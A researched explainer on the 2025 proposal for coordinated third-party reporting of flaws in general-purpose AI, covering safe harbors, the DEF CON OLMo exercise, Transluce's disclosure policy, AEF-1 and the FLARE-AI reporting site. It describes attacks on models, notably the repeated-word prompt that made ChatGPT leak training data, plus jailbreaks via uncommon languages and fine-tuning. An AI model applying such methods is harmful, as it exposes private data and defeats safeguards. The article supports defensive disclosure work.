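# "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough": the 2025 proposal for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, and its uptake

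## What is the paper, and what problem does it address?

People can use general-purpose AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for many different tasks. Their makers test them mostly with their own staff or contractors, but outsiders find flaws too. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published in March 2025 by 34 authors from 24 organizations, describes how outsiders should report these flaws. It defines a flaw as any condition or behavior that lets a system violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not it has harmed anyone yet. It proposes a standard report form, company programs that accept reports and protect the people who send them, and shared infrastructure to pass reports on to everyone affected. The proposal is modeled on software security, which has had similar arrangements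 for decades.

### The GPT-3.5 flaw

In July 2023 Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was working on an unrelated paper when he noticed that ChatGPT, if prompted to repeat the word "poem" over and over, eventually drifted into other text. He and his colleagues did not understand why until July 31, when they compared the output with a public dataset of training text and found long passages in common. ChatGPT, then running the model GPT-3.5-turbo, was reproducing its training data, including a real email address and phone number. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that $200 in query fees was enough to recover more than ten thousand training examples.

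Existing tests would have missed this because training the chatbot to answer as a helpful assistant hid the memorization. Under the standard extraction tests, GPT-3.5 looked about fifty times more private than any earlier model. The repeated word made the model drop its assistant style and emit training data 150 times more often. In a companion post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the finders estimate that people had spent over a billion hours with ChatGPT, apparently without anyone noticing the leak. In early August, other researchers independently found the same trick but didn't realize that the stray text was training data.

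The team sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on August 30, discussed the details with the company, waited the 90 days customary in software security, and published on November 28. They also sent drafts to the makers of the openly available models in which simpler methods had revealed memorization.

The repair was only partial. According to The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, OpenAI had mitigated the problem by the time of publication, but the site's reporter could still get GPT-3.5 to produce random text through Microsoft's Azure cloud, though the reporter could not confirm that this text came from the training data. Engadget's *A 'silly' attack made ChatGPT reveal real phone numbers and email addresses* describes reproducing some of the findings in ChatGPT itself. The researchers who found the flaw had warned that blocking one prompt stops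 one exploit but does not fix the underlying vulnerability, which is that the model has memorized its training data.

This outside report had several advantages. Seven of its ten authors listed Google DeepMind as an employer, they knew the conventions of security research, and OpenAI engaged with them. People without that standing need to know whom to contact, what evidence to send and how long to wait before publishing. They also need some assurance that the company will not ban or sue them for testing. After publication, as 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever'* reported, ChatGPT began flagging the request as a violation of its terms of service, so anyone checking whether the fix held risked breaking the rules.

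The case fits the 2025 proposal poorly in one respect. Nasr and his co-authors believed that their attack did not work on any other commercial model they had tested, while much of the proposal's urgency comes from transferable flaws, which are flaws in one AI system that are likely to be present in others. Its main example is jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block.

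### Why outsiders, if companies already test?

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel sort evaluators by their distance from the company that provides the system. First-party evaluators are its own staff, second-party evaluators work for it under contract, and third-party evaluators have no contract with it, though some cases fall between these categories. A third party can still have a stake in the outcome. The people who found the GPT-3.5 flaw were third parties with respect to OpenAI, even though most of them worked for a competitor.

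The case for third-party evaluation rests on scale, coverage and independence. An in-house team is small compared with the product's user base and lacks many of its users' languages and specialties. There is decent evidence for the coverage argument in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which lists flaws that outside researchers found after release. These include jailbreaks that work by switching to less common languages, and ways to remove a model's safeguards through the developer's own fine-tuning service. A company that chooses its own evaluators can also favor friendly ones, and outsiders often cannot reproduce the results of its internal tests.

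The GPT-3.5 case is better evidence for coverage than for scale. Many people used ChatGPT and several saw the symptom, but it took specialists with roughly ten terabytes of indexed web text to work out what it meant. More testers would help most if they could report what they only half understood to someone able to interpret it.

### How software security handles reports

Software security has a procedure for reporting flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the affected vendor privately, the vendor gets time to prepare a fix, and then the vulnerability and its remedy become public. CERT Coordination Center's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) defines it as gathering information from finders, coordinating the sharing of that information among stakeholders, and disclosing the problem and its mitigations. Besides the finder and the original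 vendor, the parties usually include downstream vendors, which build the vulnerable component into their own products, and the organizations and consumers who use those products. A lone finder often can't identify all of these parties, so a coordinator takes in the report and works out who else should hear about it.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this job since 1988. It was created after the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, hit about 6,000 computers that November. According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), two men spent 72 hours coordinating the response and never wanted to do it again. They concluded that similar attacks would keep coming, and one of them proposed a permanent team.

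Security people still argue about when to disclose flaws and in how much detail. They used to speak of "responsible" disclosure, but vendors called it irresponsible to publish before a patch existed, while finders said the same of slow patching. CERT/CC and many others therefore prefer "coordinated".

Bug bounties and safe harbors also matter for the AI proposal. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for reporting defects. Longpre (2024) said in a conference talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, that Google paid more than $12 million a year in bounties. In a safe harbor, a company promises not to sue or ban researchers who follow its published rules in good faith. The US Department of Justice added some protection in 2022 with a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research.

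### What AI lacks

Longpre and his co-authors find that AI has little reporting culture, hardly any reporting infrastructure and almost no legal protection for work outside traditional security. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), someone who finds a flaw usually either emails the developer and hears no more about it, or posts it on social media, where attackers can read it too. Many companies offer only an email address. Longpre said in his talk that when a flaw affects several systems, the finder has to track down contacts at each company, and may not even know which companies use the model. In a *Wired* interview excerpted in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, he said that some researchers keep quiet for fear of a ban or prosecution.

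The complaint persisted more than a year after the proposal. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. A month earlier, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) had released a demonstration version of a reporting system, FLARE-AI.

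### The work of 2024

Most of the evidence on legal protection comes from the safe harbor paper of March 2024, which reviewed the terms of service of leading AI companies and found that they prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws, including jailbreaking. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta ran bug bounties, and some companies had safe harbors, but these protections mostly covered only traditional security problems such as unauthorized account access. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

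The authors knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. They do describe the case of an artist who documented what he called a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's image generator, and whose account Midjourney repeatedly suspended without warning. Researchers also risked lawsuits, though there was little record of them. Companies can sue over unauthorized access to a computer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and over the circumvention of technical locks on copyrighted works under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Security researchers had run into both laws. The authors' example from generative AI is OpenAI's attempt to fend off the *New York Times* copyright suit by alleging that the newspaper's testing amounted to hacking.

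Nobody knows how many researchers this deters. The paper's account of chilling effects comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, and the authors acknowledge that this sample leaves out everyone who gave up before starting.

They asked for two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbor would rule out lawsuits over good-faith research, and a technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, with an appeals process for mistakes. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its own safe harbor to "academic model safety research", although they still found its scope ambiguous. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. Leading AI companies had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. But in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a June 2024 memo to Congress,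 Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) said that several other companies had indicated they would change nothing until the government made them.

Separate work dealt with what a report should contain. The standard definition of a software vulnerability requires a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a model may be biased without having such a weakness. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed the broader term "flaw", defined as unexpected behavior outside a model's stated intent and scope. In their example, everyone expects a spam filter to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is nearly worthless, but a repeatable way to get past the filter is valuable. They wanted developers to document what each model is for, so that people who find flaws could check its behavior against the documentation,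 and they wanted an independent panel to settle disputes.

That August, a public exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference tested the idea. The Allen Institute for AI offered its open language model OLMo and WildGuard, a companion model that filters harmful requests and responses. Participants had to show that the system's behavior contradicted its documentation, which the organizers had deliberately filled with overstated claims. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants produced 200 reports over two days and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

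The judges sent most submissions back at the first stage of review, typically because a hacker had found one prompt that got past the safeguards and the judges wanted evidence of a systematic failure. During the first day they introduced a $50 award for interesting single prompts, keeping $500 for systematic demonstrations. They received so many jailbreaks that by evening they had stopped accepting them for the $50 award. One security engineer, frustrated first by the high bar and then by the change of rules, persisted and won $2,350. Another participant showed that OLMo would readily give legal advice, some of it invented, which its documentation seemed to allow. The institute responded by changing the documentation to exclude legal advice, which warns careful users but doesn't change the model.

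McGregor and colleagues compare each review to a small peer review and say the event would have failed without staff to coach participants in person. A company with hundreds of millions of users could hardly offer such coaching.

In October 2024, researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held an online workshop on third-party evaluation. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports broad agreement on the need for legal protection, standardized processes and shared terms. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers who found the GPT-3.5 flaw, called his own disclosure process ad hoc and described it as "write research paper, upload to arXiv". He said it is unclear whom to tell when a flaw is in a model that other companies build on. The speakers disagreed on how far software security could serve as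 a guide. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, thought finding AI vulnerabilities was very similar to finding software ones. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence thought AI was harder because its behavior is probabilistic and the causes of harm are difficult to pin down.

### Publication and authors

Nine of the workshop's twelve speakers, including Carlini, Ellis and Chowdhury, later co-wrote the 2025 paper. The preprint appeared that March, subtitled "Towards Robust Third-Party Flaw Disclosure for General-Purpose AI". In July the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published it with "Position:" in front of the title and "Evaluation and" added before "Flaw Disclosure". A position paper argues for a view or a course of action, whereas an ordinary conference paper presents new methods or results. Acceptance at ICML therefore means that reviewers thought the argument worth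 having, but it isn't evidence that the proposals work.

The authors come from machine learning, law, security, social science and policy. Some work for companies that develop AI, including Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, which are among the 24 organizations represented. Others work for companies that would gain business if AI developers took the paper's advice. HackerOne and Bugcrowd run bounty programs for paying clients, and Longpre and Appel's summary recommends both, along with Humane Intelligence, as platforms for receiving reports. All three have people on the author list. HackerOne's two authors, Cohen and Sherrets, announced the paper in a company post, *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, which also promotes HackerOne's bounty and testing work for Anthropic. These interests are a reason to look harder at the claim that bounties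 are the right remedy, though they don't make the paper's diagnosis wrong, and much of that diagnosis predates the companies' involvement.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are not among the 24 organizations, though an OpenAI manager spoke at the workshop. Having an employee's name on the paper does not commit Google or Microsoft to anything in it.

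## What does the paper propose, and does the comparison with software security hold?

This account of the paper's three proposals draws on its ICML abstract (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) and the authors' summaries, slides and talks. Much of what works in software security should work for AI. The comparison is weaker for flaws that hurt people without an attacker being involved, and for flaws that no engineer knows how to patch.

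### The flaw report

Longpre and Appel want people who find a flaw to fill out a standard AI Flaw Report, which takes its common elements from software security. The finder names the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and identifies the policy that the behavior violates. The report also includes timestamps, and tags that help the recipient decide what to fix first. When the flaw is in a system's outputs, Longpre and Appel recommend also reporting how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts.

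An invented example shows what this involves. A pharmacist notices that a chatbot sometimes gives the wrong dose of a children's medicine. She writes a realistic question, has a short script ask it 200 times in fresh conversations, and gets a wrong dose 18 times. Her report might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| System | Name and version of the chatbot, public service, default settings |
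| Timestamps | First seen March 3; trials run March 4 and 5 |
| Description | Gives a dose above the safe maximum for a child of the stated weight |
| Steps to reproduce | Exact wording of the question, a new conversation each time, the correct dose and its source |
| Policy violated | The provider's published rule against dangerous health misinformation |
| Tags | Health; children; no attacker needed; no known injury |
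| Frequency | 18 of 200 trials (9%) |

The 9% is an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5.8% to 13.8% (Wilson method). The developer needs the frequency to check the report. At a true rate of 9%, an engineer who tries the question ten times has a 39% chance of seeing only correct answers, and might close the case. The engineer would need 32 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

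The interval covers only chance variation in the chatbot's answers to that one question. Parents will phrase it in other ways, and the chatbot may do better or worse with their wording. A finder who wanted an alarming number could also try many phrasings and report the worst. The result therefore depends heavily on which prompts count as "relevant prompts", and a careful finder would explain how she chose hers.

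The form is hard to design even with agreed fields. Longpre and colleagues note in their slides that the relevant information depends on whether the flaw has already caused harm, which makes it an incident, and whether a malicious actor is involved. If a child had taken the wrong dose, the recipients would need to know about the injury as well as the chatbot. For a jailbreak, they would need to know who could use it and for what.

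The form comes with rules of engagement for the researcher. Stanford HAI lists doing no harm to users, safeguarding privacy and reporting responsibly. Researchers should also test only the systems that the provider has declared in scope, and give the provider a chance to act before they publish. The pharmacist can follow these rules easily, because she asks her own questions from her own account. Privacy is harder to protect when researchers test whether a chatbot leaks personal data, as those who found the GPT-3.5 flaw did, because a successful test shows them a stranger's data. Useful rules would have to cover how that data is handled afterwards.

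### The provider's program

Longpre and Appel want companies to run a dedicated program with a reporting interface and a published disclosure policy. The interface should do two things that an ordinary email address does poorly. It should let people report anonymously and still talk with the company while it reproduces and mitigates the flaw, and it should help the company sort urgent reports from trivial ones.

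The policy should set out a broad scope, rules for testers and an exemption from liability for those who follow them. The broad scope is the main change from existing bug bounties, which mostly cover only traditional security. A flaw bounty would also pay for flaws in safety and trustworthiness, so the pharmacist's finding could earn a reward even though she didn't break into a system.

She may need the legal protection more than the money. Terms of service can prohibit "automatic data collection", and a company that read the phrase broadly could apply it to her script. Under the 2025 proposal, a company would commit not to take legal action without evidence that the researcher had broken its rules of engagement. The proposal also includes a technical safe harbor for her account.

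This is better for researchers than a promise that lets the company alone decide who acted in good faith, because the company has to point to a rule and to evidence that the researcher broke it. But the company still writes the rules. If it declares medical questions out of scope, the pharmacist has no protection from the start. The promise also binds only the company that makes it. Under customary safe harbor wording in software security, an organization waives only the claims it controls. If someone else sues the researcher, the organization promises to make it known that the researcher complied with its policy.

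Anonymity is harder to reconcile with the other parts of the proposal. A company can't easily pay someone it can't identify, which is one reason to put a bounty platform between them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who propose a similar system for jailbreaks, want identity checks on everyone who submits one. They have in mind reports that could help someone build a chemical weapon, and caution about who handles such material makes sense. It makes much less sense for a report about a wrong medicine dose, which any parent might notice. Identity checks can also do harm in the dangerous cases, because a researcher who is afraid to give a name may post the jailbreak publicly or keep quiet, and the jailbreak would still work in both cases.

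Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite a warning from legal scholars that a developer's record of its model's risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. Good forms and interfaces could make this problem worse, because a timestamped report that names the violated policy is such a record. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer that nobody acknowledge the report. The safe harbor protects the researcher from the company, but it doesn't address the company's fear of being sued.

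### The Disclosure Coordination Center

If the pharmacist puts her question to two rival chatbots and sees the same mistake, she has found what the paper calls a transferable flaw. Appel told Stanford HAI that such flaws recur in systems with similar training data or architectures. The pharmacist now has to tell three companies, plus the developers of an unknown number of health and parenting apps who use those companies' models, often without disclosing it.

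The proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would take her single report and work out who should get it. Longpre and Appel list training data suppliers, developers, services that host or distribute models, app makers, government agencies, and the public as possible recipients. The public would be told last, after a delay. They don't rank the other recipients, and the right set depends on the flaw. In an April 2025 talk, Longpre and colleagues described sending a report of a universal jailbreak to every developer whose models it affects, while a report of poisoned training data might also go to the data's suppliers and to products such as Cursor and Perplexity, which build on other companies' models.

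In the invented case, the Center sends the report to all three developers on the same day. It also warns the app makers it can identify, so that they can block dosing questions in the meantime, and tells the medicines regulator. One developer traces the mistake to a faulty table in a public dataset, and the Center tells the dataset's maintainers and the other two companies. The Center has set a 60-day delay before publication, but gives one company the two extra weeks it requests to test its repair. It then publishes the flaw, the pharmacist's figures and an account of what each company did. That account matters because Stanford HAI describes the Center as a public clearinghouse for both flaws and developers' efforts to address them.

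Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would do more. It would notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It would also grade each jailbreak against a standard rubric, pay finders from a bounty that the companies fund, and publish how long each model's developer took to fix its problems. Grading is the most useful addition, because a company that judges reports about its own product has a reason to call them minor, and a center that only forwards reports couldn't do much about that.

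### How far the comparison holds

The comparison with software security is strongest when one flaw affects many companies. A bug in a shared component can appear in many products, and publishing it early helps attackers exploit every product that still lacks a patch. A universal jailbreak creates the same danger. One of the paper's co-authors, writing for Bugcrowd, argues that coordinated disclosure has been critical for such cases in software and that a central body could play a similar role for AI.

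The AI coordinator would have a harder job, though. A software vendor can often check whether its product contains the faulty component. Two chatbots may share a flaw because they learned from similar text, even if they have no component in common, so somebody has to test each one. Testing too few systems would leave an affected company unwarned, but warning every company without testing would give a working attack to many more people, any of whom could leak it.

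AI outputs also vary from run to run. Software has intermittent bugs too, but variation is normal for a chatbot, and the model may change as well. As the newsletter fathomai argues in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, a system that passed a test last month may behave differently today. The paper's answer is the frequency measure, along with timestamps and system details, and it is a good one for reporting a flaw. It also addresses the problem with single-prompt reports at the 2024 DEF CON exercise.

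Showing that a repair worked is harder. If a developer repeats the pharmacist's 200 trials and sees no wrong doses, the same Wilson method still gives an upper limit of about 1.9% for the true rate. A service that answers 100,000 such questions a month could therefore still give up to about 1,900 wrong doses a month. "Fixed" has to mean that the error rate is below a threshold, which somebody has to choose.

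People disagree more about what counts as a flaw in AI than in software security. Nearly everyone accepts that a stranger shouldn't be able to read your email, but companies can reasonably differ over whether a chatbot should answer dosing questions at all, or how blunt it should be about a user's bad idea. The paper's definition includes violations of implicit policies, so a finder can report a harm that the company never promised to prevent. The company can reply that it had no such policy, or it can change the documentation, as the Allen Institute did after DEF CON. Adding a notice that the chatbot does not give medical advice, for example, would not change the 9%.

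The problem is worse for transferable flaws, because the same report may describe a violation at one company and permitted behavior at another. "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough" asks providers for broad scope and asks finders to name the policy at issue, which at least makes the disagreement explicit. Its summary doesn't say who would settle the disagreement. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee had suggested an independent panel in 2024, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies that grade their own jailbreak reports to offer an appeal to an outside expert. A biology expert can probably judge how dangerous a set of instructions is, but it is harder to imagine an expert whose ruling on political bias both sides would accept.

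Some flaws have no clean fix, such as the memorization behind the GPT-3.5 leak. Google has declined to treat disclosure programs as the right solution for jailbreaks, arguing that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. That is a fair reply about jailbreaks, where a filter can sit in front of the model. It doesn't help much with racial bias in medical imaging, which Stanford HAI gives as an example of an AI flaw, because the model's ordinary output is the problem.

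The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of Trail of Bits, a security firm, gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the patch arrives in time, the firm publishes the details 30 days later. The deadline puts pressure on vendors because they can usually meet it. Longpre and Appel would let developers ask the Center for more time, which is sensible when a repair is under way. But if nobody knows how to fix the flaw, extensions could keep it private indefinitely, so the Center would need a rule for refusing them.

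Delaying publication can also do harm. Keeping a jailbreak secret keeps the method from people who would abuse it. No attacker is involved when a model gives the wrong dose, so silence during those 60 days mainly keeps parents from learning that they should check the answer. Longpre and Appel discuss how the Center should set disclosure periods for "sensitive flaws", which leaves room to publish others quickly, but under their routing order the public still hears only after a delay. A center that applied this order to every report would be following the software procedure even in cases where the main reason for it is missing.

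### Transluce's policy and the AEF-1 standard

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco that evaluates AI systems, treats security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws differently in version 1.0 of its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, from August 2026.

To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. Malicious actors must also be able to exploit it to cause concrete harm soon, and it must have a specific, feasible technical fix. The category includes traditional software vulnerabilities and a small minority of safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce generally won't delay publication for more than 60 days unless the developer is trying in good faith to fix the problem and both sides agree to wait. Trail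 of Bits allows a month longer for a patch. If the vulnerability may transfer to other systems, Transluce may also tell other developers and the platforms that host the affected systems.

Transluce mostly studies behavioral flaws, including flattery of users, manipulation and poor handling of mental health. For these flaws, it decides case by case whether to give the developer any advance notice. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the provider is likely to make it during the notice period, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. Public knowledge of such a flaw may help consumers choose a safer product without helping attackers much.

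The pharmacist's finding would almost certainly count as behavioral, since nobody has to exploit it. Transluce could warn the three companies and publish a week later, or publish at once. That timing seems right for a wrong dose, and the 2025 proposal would be better if the Center's rules made a similar distinction.

Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but its definition of a security vulnerability excludes jailbreaks that have no feasible fix. This problem arises in practice for models with downloadable weights, because a developer can't patch the copies that people already have. Transluce covers the worst of these cases with an exception that lets it withhold details when publishing them would foreseeably do more harm than good.

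Another exception gives companies a reason to adopt safe harbors. Transluce may skip advance notice for any provider that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough" asks companies for legal protection as a matter of good practice, whereas Transluce imposes a small penalty for refusing it. Users could also be harmed if a serious vulnerability became public before the company could act. Transluce also warns that confidentiality agreements, which it may sign in exchange for privileged access, can prevent it from following the policy at all.

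The policy exists partly because of AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organizations. Requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they discover. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the listing for the forum's launch event, names Sean McGregor, a co-author of the 2025 paper, among the speakers. The forum's open letter of September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, cites early adoption of AEF-1 by Transluce, the evaluator METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio.

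The 2025 paper mostly proposes changes for companies to make, and it also proposes that someone build a center. An evaluator can adopt AEF-1 without waiting for either. But AEF-1 is a standard for organizations that conduct evaluations, so it doesn't apply to the pharmacist.

Most of the dispute over AEF-1 concerns independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complains that the standard, at roughly 19 pages, leaves gaps that ordinary conflict-of-interest policies close. It includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the provider or a direct competitor, which doesn't cover people who recently left the company or hope to join it. He cites an assessment of Anthropic in which the answer was "No" even though one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. He also argues that AEF-1 cannot stop an evaluator from going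 easy on a company to be invited back.

These gaps matter more under a policy like Transluce's than under a fixed deadline, which leaves an evaluator few chances to favor a company. Under such a policy, the evaluator decides case by case whether to publish a flaw now, later or never, so readers have to trust its motives and will rarely find out about the flaws it chose not to publish.

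## Has the reporting and coordination system been built?

Part of the system exists. On July 1, 2026, a team that included many of the 2025 paper's authors released FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), an open-source website where anyone can write a standard flaw report and address it to several organizations at once. It was a demonstration, and only a few organizations were receiving reports through it. The CERT Coordination Center has connected its own platform to FLARE-AI and could do some of the work that the paper proposed for a Disclosure Coordination Center, mainly for security flaws. A bill in Congress would set up a national database of AI flaws, but it had apparently not reached the House floor by mid-September.

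### The forms that already existed

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents. Four of them belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of the others belong to security bodies, such as CERT/CC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), or to public collections of AI failures, such as the AI Incident Database. Only 3 of the 12 allow anonymous reports, 9 offer a way to make a flaw public, and 8 have arrangements for coordinating with other organizations. The forms run from 7 fields to 53, as this selection shows:

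| Form | What it accepts | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI | All incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
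| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

The figure for coordination probably overstates how much operators share reports, because it counts those that have a process for sharing, however rarely they use it. Three of the four company forms are among the eight, yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when a competitor's model could plausibly have the same flaw. One of the 12 systems, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is a framework that some governments use internally, so the public can't submit anything through it.

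Even a long form can omit important information. Developers told the team that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Of these details, most forms collect only the model's name. Recipients also said they need to know whether the finder has already published the flaw so they can decide what to handle first, but only CERT/CC and Google ask for this.

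Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Security researchers tried early versions of the site by reporting real flaws they had already found. People who send reports wanted a short form, but recipients wanted detail.

Longpre and colleagues identified five design problems from the survey and these conversations. Reporting channels are hard to find. Their scope is often unclear, and they classify flaws in incompatible ways. They collect inconsistent information and miss details that recipients need. Recipients seldom pass reports on. Few forms explain what to do with material that is illegal to possess.

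The experts came from companies, universities, security organizations and advocacy groups, mostly in North America and Europe. None took part as an ordinary user, although FLARE-AI is meant for them too. The team therefore knows much more about what security researchers want from the form than about what would stop an ordinary user, such as a parent, from finishing it.

### Filing a report

On FLARE-AI, the pharmacist from the invented example would first answer three yes/no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. She would answer no to all three. Her answers about harm and intent would determine which fields she sees later and whether she files a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. Her report would presumably be a hazard.

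She then identifies the chatbot, describes the mistake and classifies its likely effects. The form requires only six fields, though the longest path has 30. She can choose "unknown" if she doesn't know which model the chatbot runs on, and can leave out her contact details. Once she selects the product, the form links to its maker's policies, which should help her name the one that the behavior violates.

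The optional fields hold most of what an engineer would need to check her claim, including the steps to reproduce the mistake and statistics on how often it happens. The team kept them optional because security researchers warned that too many required fields would discourage people. But someone who fills in only the required fields may send a report much like the single-prompt ones that the DEF CON judges kept returning. The company would have to ask for the rest, which may be impossible if the finder left no contact details.

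Even the form's opening questions can be hard to answer. The paper's sample report describes researchers who extracted part of a commercial model's weights during testing, and it lists this as having caused real-world harm. That makes sense if copying a company's secrets counts as harm to its property. Someone else could reasonably answer that there was no real-world harm, and the form would then show them different fields.

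At the end, the pharmacist gets a machine-readable report, a file that labels each piece of information so that a recipient's software can sort it or convert it to another format. She can download it without sending it to anyone, and FLARE-AI does not store a copy by default. She can also choose recipients from a list of developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases. The site preselects likely recipients based on her answers, but she can change the selection. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organizations through their separate forms could take a day or more, so a working version would save her a lot of effort.

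The site handles child sexual abuse material separately because possessing it, or submitting it as evidence, may be a crime. If a finder says a flaw involves such material, the site blocks the report and explains which authorities to contact. Of the 12 surveyed systems, only the AI Incident Database has such guidance on its form, though Google directs researchers to a separate process for illegal content.

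Child safety experts had suggested splitting these reports in two, sending the evidence to the authorities and a version without it through FLARE-AI. Blocking the whole report is safer for the finder, but the developer won't hear about the problem unless an authority passes it on or the finder contacts the company separately.

### What happens at CERT/CC

Addressing a report to several organizations is only part of what the 2025 paper proposed. Longpre and Appel called for a central organization that would also triage flaws, or sort them by urgency. FLARE-AI leaves triage to the recipients. It suggests recipients based on what the finder enters, so if the pharmacist tested only one chatbot, the site can't determine whether rival chatbots make the same mistake.

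CERT/CC runs a platform called VINCE (the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment) for handling reports of software vulnerabilities. Greg Strom, a software engineer at CERT/CC's parent institute, did the technical work of connecting VINCE to FLARE-AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC specialists will review incoming reports and, when warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and companies that build on their products. They can also publish a vulnerability note and assign a CVE identifier, the standard public label for a vulnerability, so that users of an affected product can look it up.

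This is the closest thing yet to the proposed Center, and CERT/CC brings decades of experience to it. But Carnegie Mellon University describes the review mostly in the future tense and gives no example of a flaw that has gone through it. The university's account also comes from people with a stake in the project. Lauren McIlvenny, the technical director who explains the process, co-wrote both the 2025 paper and the FLARE-AI paper.

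The bigger limitation is that coordination would mainly cover security flaws. The survey classes CERT/CC's own form as accepting only vulnerabilities, and FLARE-AI's routing rules send security vulnerabilities there. A universal jailbreak might well get a coordinator, but the pharmacist's report would more likely go to the developers and an incident database, and nobody would be responsible for testing rival chatbots, warning app makers or setting a publication date. This is a serious gap because the 2025 paper set out to extend disclosure beyond security. The university also hopes that FLARE-AI will feed a proposed federal clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, but that too would mainly help with security flaws.

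### What was missing at launch

Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that much remained unfinished. The site sent reports directly to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it produced a list of recipients and a file that the finder had to download and send. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had advised on the design, but this did not commit them to accepting reports. By early December the team appeared to have published no usage figures and announced no new recipients.

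There is also no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more flaw reports or faster fixes. Sessions with security researchers exposed confusing terms and missing options, which the team corrected. This made the form easier to fill in, but Longpre and colleagues leave FLARE-AI's effect on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future work. A good test would compare FLARE-AI reports with reports sent through existing forms by how many reached the right team, how many the company confirmed and how long the repairs took.

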